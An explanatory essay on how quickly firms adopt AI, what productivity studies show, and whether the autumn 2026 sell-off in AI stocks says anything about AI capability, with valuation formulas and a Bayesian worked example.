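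Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve. If *p* is the share of firms that use it, then

dp/dt = r p (1 − p)

Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few firms are left to adopt. If *p* is the share of firms using the technology, the odds of use, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by a factor of *e*^*r* each year, where the constant *r* sets the pace.

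Suppose 20% of firms use AI and *r* is 0.5 a year. The odds that a firm uses AI start at 0.25. After two years they grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, to 0.68, which means about 40% of firms use AI. Over the same two years, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the late-2026 pace, it grows about a hundredfold.

A rate of 0.5 fits the Census data well. The rise from 17.3% to 24.6% in a little under eleven months implies almost exactly that rate, and the rise from 3.7% to 10% under the older survey wording implies roughly the same. METR estimates that the pace of capability progress roughly doubled over this time, yet firms seem to have adopted AI at much the same rate throughout.

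The comparison shows how quickly the gap can widen between what AI can do and what most firms do with it. The two quantities aren't directly comparable, because a share that starts at 20% can't grow elevenfold. A higher *r* would narrow the gap only partly. With *r* at 1.0, the share of firms using AI would rise from 20% to 65% in two years. With *r* at 0.5, going from 20% to 80% would take about five and a half years.

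### Many users, few hours

User counts make adoption look very fast. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users on September 29, 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. The two totals aren't comparable, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month. Neither total shows what people use AI for.

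Surveys of firms' AI use disagree widely because they cover different firms and count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with one by the consultancy McKinsey and with payment records from Ramp, a corporate card provider. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) describes more than half of "all businesses" as paying for AI, but Ramp's records cover only businesses in its transaction data. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia.

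| Evidence | Who it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, early October 2026 | A nationally representative sample of US employers | 24.6% used AI in the previous two weeks |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's transaction data | 55.9% paid for an AI product that month |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion | Nearly 90% said their organisation regularly used AI |
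| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | 69% of firms used AI |

Workers can also adopt AI before their employers do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, when about 18% of firms reported using AI. Some of the difference comes from large firms employing more people, and some may come from staff using chatbots without the knowledge of the person who fills in the firm's survey.

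The economic effect of AI depends on how many hours people use it and how much it adds to each hour. Narayanan cites a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If AI made each hour of use 25% more productive, labour productivity would have risen by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that they chose measures that make adoption look slow. The study is now old, and AI agents have since become able to take on whole projects.

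More recent evidence still points to shallow use, at least among managers. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, slightly under 4% of a forty-hour week. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, their total output would rise by about 0.9%, which would be hard to notice. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. Programmers use AI far more than senior managers do, so some workers are well above the 1.5-hour average.

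The Census Bureau found little effect on jobs either. Tabarrok reports that in the bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest were almost evenly split between increases and decreases.

### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

In August 2025 investors sold shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other AI companies after news of a report that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects had brought no measurable financial return. The report, *The GenAI Divide*, came from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, describes its evidence as interviews with 150 executives, a survey of 350 employees and a review of 300 projects. The report itself lists interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry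 conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, none of which is a random sample.

The headline also misstated the result. NANDA found that 60% of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. On those figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the other 95% had never run one. Success meant that users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that saved staff a little time would not count. The 5% figure excluded general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which nearly 40% of organisations had deployed.

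Kahn notes that NANDA designs protocols for networks of AI agents and might benefit if people believe current methods fail, though there was no sign that this had skewed its results. High failure rates were also not new. The consulting firm Capgemini had reported in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and the stock market had not reacted.

NANDA's explanation for the failures fits the history of electrification. The researchers concluded that organisations had not learned how to use the models or redesign work around them, though executives tended to blame the models themselves. Tools bought from a supplier succeeded 67% of the time, three times as often as tools that companies built themselves. Some companies build their own because of privacy or legal rules, so regulation can push them towards the less successful option.

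A later survey by Yotzov and colleagues, with a far larger sample, partly supported this account by finding that most firms had seen no effect on productivity. But that result covers entire firms, including those that barely used AI, so it doesn't show that 95% of serious attempts fail. Investors in 2025 had treated a weak finding about adoption as conclusive evidence about the technology itself.

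### Two trials with software developers

Software is where AI is strongest and was adopted earliest, so a July 2025 result from METR surprised many people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to work on software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

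Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects had strict standards and more than a million lines of code each. Someone who knows a project that well has less to gain from a tool without that knowledge, and more to correct in its output. Becker and colleagues warned that their result didn't mean AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would fail in this one. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now several generations old.

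METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial and by an estimated 4% for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

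METR considered these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because AI had become too popular for the experiment to work. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the tasks where it helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made people choosier. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to programmers' work in late 2026, and the second trial can't show how large the speed-up has become.

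People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the typical respondent said that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. Three questions about how much more valuable their work had become produced lower median answers, between 1.4 and 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI to do things that are quick but not very important, such as building an interactive dashboard that nobody needed. METR also suspects exaggeration. It looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two measures, and concluded that the two whose public work it could inspect had both overstated the gain.

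Even when AI makes individual workers more productive, their employers may not benefit. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams up to May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. AI can write code in minutes, but if a colleague still has to read it line by line, much of the time saved is lost waiting for review.

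## Why AI investment can collapse while capability rises

A share in a company is a claim on its future profits. An AI developer's models can get much better while its shares lose value, because profit also depends on what customers will pay, when they start paying, what the developer owes its lenders and whether politicians let it build. *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (American Affairs, 2026), an essay sceptical of the industry, asks whether language models create enough value to justify trillions of dollars of investment, which even a very useful technology may not do.

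### What a share price measures

The simplest valuation formula assumes that a company's cash flow, the money left for its owners after costs and investment, grows at a constant rate for ever:

price = C / (r − g)

Here C is next year's cash flow and g is its annual growth rate. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return that investors demand. They could lend to the government at almost no risk, so they want that interest rate plus something extra for the risk of owning shares. A dollar that arrives in a year is therefore worth 1/(1 + r) today, and one that arrives in two years is worth 1/(1 + r)². Adding up today's values of all the future payments gives the formula, as long as r is larger than g.

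With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 7%, the price is 33 times cash flow. If investors come to expect growth of 5%, the price falls by 40%, to 20 times cash flow, although the company's technology, customers and current profit are the same. The drop is large because the price depends on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, which has widened from three percentage points to five.

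| What changes | Discount rate | Growth rate | Price as a multiple of the original cash flow | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 7% | 33.3 | – |
| Investors expect slower growth | 10% | 5% | 20.0 | 40% |
| Interest rates rise by one point | 11% | 7% | 25.0 | 25% |
| Both of these | 11% | 5% | 16.7 | 50% |
| All the cash arrives two years late | 10% | 7% | 27.5 | 17% |
| Competition halves the cash flow | 10% | 7% | 16.7 | 50% |

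No company can grow at 7% forever, because it would eventually outgrow the economy. Analysts usually forecast the first several years separately and apply the formula only to later years. Distant profits still matter a lot, especially for a company that loses money today. If the discount rate rises from 10% to 11%, a payment due next year loses 0.9% of its present value, but a payment due in ten years loses 8.7%.

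Investors can also start with a share price and calculate the profits that would justify it. Dean Baker, a senior economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, did this for Nvidia before its shares crashed. He calculated that for buyers to get a return of 15% or 20% a year, Nvidia would have to earn 25% or 30% of all corporate profits in 2036. Baker thought this far-fetched. Somebody who expected AI to transform the economy could agree, because AI could do so without enriching one chip company that much.

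### Who keeps the benefit

Suppose an AI model saves a law firm $100 of work on each contract and costs its developer $10 to run. Without competition, the developer might charge $60 and make $50. If a rival then offers a nearly equal model for $12, the developer has to charge about the same. Its profit falls to about $2 per contract, while the law firm's gain rises from $40 to about $88. The technology is still as good as it was, and the law firm will probably use it more.

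Open-weight models push prices down further. Any company with suitable chips can run one and sell access to it, so the price tends towards the cost of running it. A developer with a better model can charge extra only for work where the difference matters, and only until rivals catch up. Rising capability can therefore make share prices fall, if the improvement is in cheap competing models.

China's stock market may offer an example. The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026) describes a 40% fall in less than four months in the STAR50, an index of leading AI and chip companies on the mainland, which wiped out about $480 billion. The reported causes were worries about demand for AI and curbs on Chinese exports. Yet Baker's *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (2026) notes that Chinese AI was gaining world market share at the time. Baker's evidence is a usage ranking from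 OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, so it covers only one part of the market. It still fits the pattern, because a company can win users by charging very little and earn very little profit from them.

### Debts that fall due before the revenue

A company can be right about AI's eventual value and still go bankrupt before that value is realised. The most exposed companies are "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which borrow heavily to build data centres and rent out the computing power. The biggest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, mostly have other profitable businesses to support them.

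In a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the economist Servaas Storm warns that AI companies are borrowing to buy chips that may be economically obsolete within two or three years. The companies have to repay the loans from the chips' revenue while customers still want to use them. A company that borrows $10 billion at 8% must pay about $3.9 billion a year to clear the debt in three years, but only $2.2 billion a year if it has six. Faster progress in chip design therefore makes the debt on existing chips harder to repay. Storm also thinks that developers' strategy of scaling up models must fail technically, but the argument about debt doesn't depend on that.

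Even the hyperscalers are spending more than they take in. In August 2026 the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings forecast that six of them would together have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and not recover until 2029, according to a report by the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻, *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). On that forecast, investors in these companies have more than two years to wait for returns, and a further delay or a rise in interest rates would reduce the present value of those returns.

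AI start-ups are even less able to wait. When funding dried up in 2022, software companies laid off staff and survived on subscriptions from existing customers. David Cahn, in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026), points out that most AI companies have few staff to lay off and spend almost all their money on computing power. If they stop buying it, they have no product. Cahn expects them either to raise money at much lower valuations or to go bankrupt.

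### Circular deals

In a circular deal, a supplier gives its customer the money to buy its products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit. But it has paid out $3 billion more in cash than it has received, in exchange for a stake in the developer. An investor who mistook the $7 billion for recurring cash income, and valued it at 33 times that amount, would add more than $230 billion to their valuation of the chipmaker.

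A chipmaker's investment in a developer that buys its chips can be sound. If the developer later earns enough from its own customers, the stake pays off. Otherwise, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment. Once it stops supplying the money, its reported growth disappears and its sales fall.

Cahn lists circularity among the reasons spending had become unsustainable. *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026), published on November 23, went further, stating that questionable financing deals appeared to have supported Nvidia and the AI economy as a whole. According to Bomey, Reuters had reported three days earlier that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating Nvidia's accounting. An investigation makes further deals of this kind harder to arrange, even without a finding of wrongdoing.

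### Bets that could not all pay off

Besides the conflicting bets on model developers and on the firms that build on their models, Leicht describes conflicting bets on where data centres will be. A few countries with cheap energy might run AI for the whole world, or every country might insist on its own computing capacity. Investors have backed both the Gulf states' plans to become global hubs and smaller powers' plans for national systems. As it becomes clearer which future is coming, the losing projects will drop in value, and nervous investors may sell the winners too. Leicht also allows for a milder outcome, in which investors move their money to other AI companies.

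All these bets rely on political support, because governments grant the permits and grid connections, decide how copyright law applies to training, and buy AI themselves. Leicht expected trouble to start with disappointment about AI, which would make the industry lose its political support and then its investors. But in November 2026, voters turned against data centres while models were improving quickly, and investors then sold their shares.

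### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) that a rise in US interest rates late in the summer had raised borrowing costs for the neoclouds. Share prices kept climbing for a while, and on October 6 Nvidia and the Nasdaq Composite, a US index dominated by technology companies, reached record highs.

On November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters overwhelmingly backed candidates and ballot measures that aimed to restrict data centres. Residents objected to the strain on local power and water supplies. The Dow Jones index of large US companies rose 3% the next day, though many technology shares fell.

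On November 5, the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, Nvidia 9.3%, CoreWeave 9.8% and the chipmaker AMD 17.3%, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The S&P 500, a broad index of US shares, had its worst day since April 2025. CoreWeave's credit default swaps, which insure its lenders against default, rose to a record price.

The obvious change that day was in how many data centres investors thought companies would be able to build. The day's other news doesn't explain the fall. Fewer Americans had claimed unemployment benefits, and summer productivity growth had beaten forecasts. The yield on ten-year government bonds slipped from 4.90% to 4.84%, which on its own should have made shares slightly more valuable. Investors may also have wanted a larger reward for risk, since a measure of expected volatility rose by more than 65%.

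The pattern of losses supports this. Over the whole week, CoreWeave fell 15.4% and the memory chipmaker Micron 22%, while Microsoft rose 1.7% and Amazon 7.9%. Baker's *The Beginning of the End for the AI Bubble?* (2026) offers an explanation. Limits on construction threaten the whole business of neoclouds, which do little except build and rent out data centres. Hyperscalers were borrowing to fund a building race that might never pay off, so the limits might leave them better off. Oracle, the hyperscaler with no large profitable business outside AI, fell 11.2%, and its longest-dated debt yielded more than 8.7%, a level typical of junk bonds.

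Jensen Huang then resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November amid a scandal. On November 16 Nvidia fell another 4%, and traders thought it nearly certain that the US central bank would raise interest rates again in December, according to Xinhua. The same report quotes David Kelly, chief global strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, who saw "a lot of technology doubts right now". So at least some professionals connected the falls with AI itself, though it is unclear from Kelly's remark whether the doubts were about what models can do or what they will earn.

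Neither Nvidia's strong results that week nor Anthropic's stock market listing stopped the selling. On November 19 Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in the biggest listing ever. They reached $115.10 that day and closed at $88.91 the next, 23% below the high. People who bought near the high lost money, but Anthropic had already received $83 a share. A later fall in the share price hurts a company's funding only when it wants to sell more shares, borrow against them or use them to pay staff.

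From October 6 to the close on November 20, Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value, or more than $2.5 trillion. The Nasdaq lost 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%. This time the hyperscalers fell too, with Alphabet down 10.3% over the week and Meta 12.6%. Baker conceded that Alphabet's loss undermined the idea that the hyperscalers could walk away almost unharmed.

The following Monday, Nvidia reversed its decision not to rehire Huang. Its shares rose from Friday's low of $124.50 to around $170, according to Baystreet.ca's *Why Nvidia's Rebound Faded*. A German market report, *Nvidia-Aktie nach +20%* (2026), puts the rebound at almost 38% before selling resumed. The shares were still more than a quarter below their October peak at that point. Nothing about AI had changed over the weekend, so a good part of the earlier loss was probably due to concern about who would run the company.

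AI shares recovered further at the start of December. On December 1 the S&P 500 rose for a third straight day, its first such run since before Halloween, according to CNA's *Nvidia and other AI stocks recover more of their losses* (2026). Three days later, the report about OpenAI's missed revenue targets sent Nvidia's shares down again, and Inquisitr reported that the Nasdaq was down 2.4% that afternoon.

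We can't divide the two-month fall neatly between interest rates, elections, Nvidia's troubles and doubts about profits. Baker observes in *The AI Bubble Monitor* (2026) that nobody has identified an event that caused the crash of the 1990s technology boom, even after 25 years. Reporters attribute falls to whatever happened on the same day, which is weak evidence. The split between neoclouds and hyperscalers after the vote, and Nvidia's jump when Huang returned, are better evidence because each matches a particular cause.

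### Have companies cut their spending?

On October 30, more than three weeks into the sell-off, four hyperscalers still planned capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Meta had just raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Before the crash, the research firm TrendForce had raised its forecast for growth in hyperscaler capital spending in 2027 from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

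After the election, Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst, still expected more than $1 trillion of spending in 2027. But he now thought that growth in spending would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029, as Oreskovic reported in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026).

| Forecast | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global Ratings, August | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX | – | Over $1.3 trillion |
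| TrendForce, before the crash | Nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |
| The companies' own plans, late October | Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon | $720–740 billion | – |
| Ives, November 5 | Large technology companies and hyperscalers | – | Over $1 trillion |

The forecasts cover different companies, so Ives's lower figure doesn't show a cut. It does show that a well-known optimist expected spending to grow more slowly, which can be enough to lower a chipmaker's share price. Under the valuation formula, Nvidia's shares could fall by 40% even if its customers never bought fewer chips from one year to the next.

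Microsoft, which had committed more than $80 billion to renting computing power from other companies, has cancelled some of its plans. The Securities Times's *逐步终止！美国科技巨头，大动作* (2026) reports that Microsoft dropped a deal worth about $3 billion with the neocloud Nscale in Britain because the site would not get power until the 2030s. It also reports that Microsoft withdrew from a letter of intent for 1.35 gigawatts of capacity in West Virginia and decided against renewing a Texas expansion plan worth tens of billions of dollars, though existing contracts there continue. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026) reports that Microsoft also declined to renew a contract with Oracle and has been switching off the rented capacity in recent months.

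Baker takes the cancellations as a sign that Microsoft doesn't need the capacity, and argues that it could have found power for the British site if it had wanted to. But the reported reasons are that Oracle's servers used an older generation of Nvidia chips that no longer met Microsoft's requirements, and that managers were unhappy with the neoclouds' high prices and late deliveries. A company could have those complaints even while demand for AI was booming. Still, Microsoft was discussing whether to sign any more neocloud contracts at all, which is bad news for companies that have borrowed money expecting to get them.

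Other companies may move their spending abroad. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said after the vote that every hyperscaler was considering whether to build outside the United States. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said its American expansion would go ahead. By early December 2026, share prices had fallen severely, credit had become more expensive for the weakest borrowers and some projects had been cancelled, but there was no sign yet that total capital spending had fallen. The episode would be a full investment bust only if that spending fell and share prices stayed low for longer.

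### OpenAI's revenue and the Bank of England's warning

Investors reacted strongly to news about OpenAI because AI spending eventually has to pay for itself. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

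Some of the apparent weakness comes from accounting. In September many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a partner sells $100 of access to OpenAI's models and keeps $20, OpenAI can count either $100 or $80. The change from $70 billion to $50 billion therefore didn't mean that customers had left.

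The two flat months are harder to dismiss. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost triple the figure a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. A company can afford that for a while if revenue is tripling every year, but not if revenue has stopped growing.

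GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly more reliable than GPT-6 Astra on *Humanity's First Exam*, so OpenAI's models were improving while its revenue stood still. This rules out a simple link between capability and revenue. But two months is too short to establish a trend, and the figures don't show whether customers bought less, paid lower prices or switched to a competitor.

The Bank of England is worried about the consequences if the expected profits from AI don't arrive. In late November it warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and thought share prices were still stretched on some measures, even after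 recent falls.

Debt makes a crash more dangerous because losses can spread to lenders. Shareholders who lose half their money are poorer, but they can't demand that the company repay them. If a neocloud can't repay its loans, its lenders lose money too, and they may be insurers or pension funds that owe that money to other people. Where the financing is opaque, lenders also can't tell which borrowers are exposed to a failure, so they may stop lending to sound companies as well. The Bank warned about this kind of contagion without judging whether AI works.

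### Baker's reading and Cahn's

Baker saw the autumn falls in share prices as the start of a bubble deflating, and welcomed them. A bubble sends money to the wrong places and does more damage when it bursts the larger it has grown, so Baker would have preferred it to burst a year earlier. Shares could fall much further. After the 1990s boom, the Nasdaq lost almost 80% of its value and the S&P 500 about half, and even companies such as McDonald's took big losses.

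Cahn thinks investors have finally noticed that spending on data centres had grown far beyond what anyone could sustain. But Cahn also thinks AI itself has never been stronger, citing advances from the previous six months: AI that designs chips and circuit boards, AI that does doctoral-level battery research, and products that improve as soon as their makers plug in a newer model. Cahn had drawn a similar distinction a year before the crash, forecasting in *AI in 2026* that data centres and human-level AI would be delayed while users adopted AI faster.

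Cahn is an early-stage investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia and has a financial interest in this view. Sequoia has announced a partnership with Form Energy, the company in the battery example, and several of the other items are demonstrations or companies' own announcements. But Cahn also predicts that the public market's losses are "probably just the beginning" and that many start-ups will fail, which a start-up investor has little incentive to say. Independent tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute support the general claim that capability rose quickly in 2026. The forecast of faster adoption has less support, at least among US firms, whose use of AI has grown at a steady rate in the Census Bureau's survey.

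Cahn and Baker agree on more than their titles suggest. Both think investors overpaid for data centres, circular deals helped them do it, and prices can fall further. Baker's posts are about finance and contain little about what the models can do, so Cahn's list of advances doesn't contradict them. They disagree about how much economic value will appear once the excess has gone, and when. Cahn expects it in 2027.

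OpenAI's flat revenue somewhat supports Baker's view. The runaway demand for Nvidia's chips would support Cahn's if all the buyers were paying with their own money, but some may be spending money that Nvidia invested in them. Baker suggests watching the official price index for computer products and components, which had been rising at a double-digit rate for a year and a half, for slower increases as a sign of weaker demand. Slower increases could also mean that factories had caught up with orders. Revenue from customers outside the AI industry would be a better guide, since a chipmaker can't create it by investing in its own buyers.

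## What a crash or weak adoption reveals about capability

If AI companies can't earn back what they have spent, a plausible reason is that their models aren't good enough. Customers try the products and investors read the accounts, so sales and share prices could contain information about capability that benchmarks miss. How much they contain depends on what else could have caused the same sales and prices.

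### Would a short path to AGI rule out a bubble?

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, draws the most ambitious inference about AI capability from financial conditions. LLMs are large language models, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across roughly the whole range of mental work. The post argues that if LLMs were a quick path to AGI, we would certainly not be in a bubble. By this argument, if we are in a bubble, LLMs are not a quick path to AGI.

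The conclusion follows if the premise is true, and simple arithmetic supports the premise. The post cites an estimate that big technology companies need $2 trillion of AI revenue by 2030 to justify their spending. World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so the makers of an AI that could do most human work would need to collect less than 2% of that output.

But the post also defines a bubble as when AI companies can't charge enough to justify the investment, and says AI could be "completely transformational" during one. It says this could happen because open-weight models are only a few months to a year behind the best models, which limits what the leading companies can charge.

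That reason applies to AGI as much as to a chatbot. If a developer built AGI and an open-weight equivalent followed nine months later, the developer could charge high prices for those nine months, but after that most of the benefit would go to users. The premise therefore holds only if the first developer would keep its lead or earn enough in those months to cover all its costs. Progress toward AGI could also be fast by most people's standards and still too slow for lenders. A bubble is therefore evidence only against AGI that arrives soon enough, and with little enough competition, to repay today's investors.

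Several of the post's signs of a bubble concern adoption: businesses have had low returns from AI, unemployment hasn't soared, and there has been no flood of new software. A commenter replied that even if AGI were three to five years away, we shouldn't expect most of the missing effects until shortly before it arrived, because AI that is still worse than people at most tasks has a limited economic effect. The author answered that a curve about to flatten looks the same as one about to take off. That is true, but it also means that we can't tell from the lack of upheaval so far which curve we are on.

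Another commenter argued that scaling would continue after a bust. The commenter estimated that by about 2031 developers could train models with 200 to 400 times the compute of the best models in use when the comment was written, and that a burst bubble might cut that multiple by two-thirds. Survivors such as Google could hire researchers from the failed companies and take over their half-finished data centres. The commenter also thought it very conservative to expect the leading developer's revenue to reach $50 billion a year by 2030. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about that level in 2026.

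The post gave this scenario a probability of perhaps 20%, mainly because each new model still breaks down on problems unlike its training data. That objection is about how the models work, so it would be just as strong or weak if AI companies were very profitable.

Slower progress could make AI companies more profitable, because they could earn money from each model for longer before it became obsolete. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and brings in $1 billion a month after running costs. Its developer loses $4 billion if a better rival makes it obsolete after six months, but makes $8 billion if progress slows and the model stays competitive for eighteen months.

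Someone else objected that open-weight developers can copy a frontier model within half a year, so if frontier models stopped improving, these developers would catch up and push prices down to running costs. Whether a plateau would help or hurt profits therefore depends on how fast followers catch up. This matters because a crash is evidence of a plateau only if plateaus make crashes more likely.

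### How much a crash should change an estimate

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move a probability. It uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. We update the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

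Suppose that before any crash, someone puts the probability of a capability plateau at 20%, or odds of 0.25. They think a crash has a 60% chance if capability has stalled and a 25% chance if it hasn't, because interest rates, politics and debt can also cause a crash. The likelihood ratio is 2.4, so a crash raises the odds of a plateau to 0.6, or a probability of 37.5%.

Suppose AI systems then produce strong new results, which are 10% likely during a plateau and 80% likely otherwise. The likelihood ratio is one eighth, which cuts the odds of a plateau to 0.075 and the probability to about 7%. The order of events makes no difference. Seeing the results first would have lowered the probability from 20% to 3%, and the crash would then have raised it to the same 7%.

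| Evidence | Chance if there is a plateau | Chance if there isn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a plateau, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crash | 60% | 25% | 2.4 | 37.5% |
| No crash | 40% | 75% | 0.53 | 12% |
| Strong new results | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 3% |
| A crash and strong new results | 6% | 20% | 0.3 | 7% |
| Slow adoption by firms | 70% | 60% | 1.17 | 23% |

If a crash is evidence of a capability plateau, a boom is evidence against one. On these numbers, each period without a crash should have lowered a sceptic's estimate of the probability of a plateau.

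Slow adoption is only weak evidence that capability progress has stalled, because we would expect slow adoption whether or not it had. US firms adopted AI at about the same rate in 2026 as in the two previous years, although METR estimates that capability progress had roughly doubled in speed. If adoption hardly responds when progress speeds up, it probably wouldn't respond much to a stall either, at least for a few years.

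The calculation for the crash and the results assumes they are separate pieces of evidence. People often break this assumption by counting one event several times. A fall in Nvidia's shares, higher borrowing costs for neoclouds and a cancelled data centre may all come from the same change of mood. Giving each its own ratio of 2.4 would raise the probability of a plateau from 20% to 78%. Warnings can be overcounted in the same way. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies, counted 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international bodies and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, against fewer than ten in the previous decade. Most of those institutions were presumably looking at the same prices.

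The ratio of 2.4 also assumes that we know only that a crash happened. In autumn 2026 we know about higher interest rates, a vote against data centres and a scandal at Nvidia. If those would probably have caused a crash anyway, the ratio should be much closer to one. At 1.2, the crash moves the estimate from 20% to 23%. If a crash instead followed the failure of several companies' largest training runs, the failed runs would be the evidence, and the share prices would add little.

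### August 2025

In August 2025, several kinds of bad news for AI arrived within a few weeks. GPT-5 disappointed users, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had "totally screwed up" its release. He also told reporters that in bubbles, smart people get overexcited about "a kernel of truth". The MIT report about failed pilots followed, and AI shares fell. *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) presented the backlash as validating the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had criticised LLMs for years.

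Each item concerned something different. GPT-5's reception was about one product and how OpenAI launched it. Altman's remark was about investors, and his phrase "a kernel of truth" implies that he thought the technology was real. The MIT figure was a poor measure of adoption. The fall in share prices was about investment, and was partly a reaction to the other news. Only GPT-5 was direct evidence of what AI could do, and even then OpenAI could have had a better model that it hadn't released.

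A failed pilot at an insurance company doesn't confirm that a research lab has run out of ideas. People found the combination of reports convincing because they all pointed the same way, so each seemed to confirm the others.

Measurements soon showed that capability had not stalled. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about twelve hours, more than five times GPT-5's. Even the lower end of its wide confidence interval was more than double GPT-5's figure.

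### Zitron on what AI has to earn

Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, opens *AI Is Slowing Down* (June 2026) by arguing that AI companies have promised to spend so much that they can't afford to slow down. That argument is about money, though the title alone might lead a reader to expect flat test scores.

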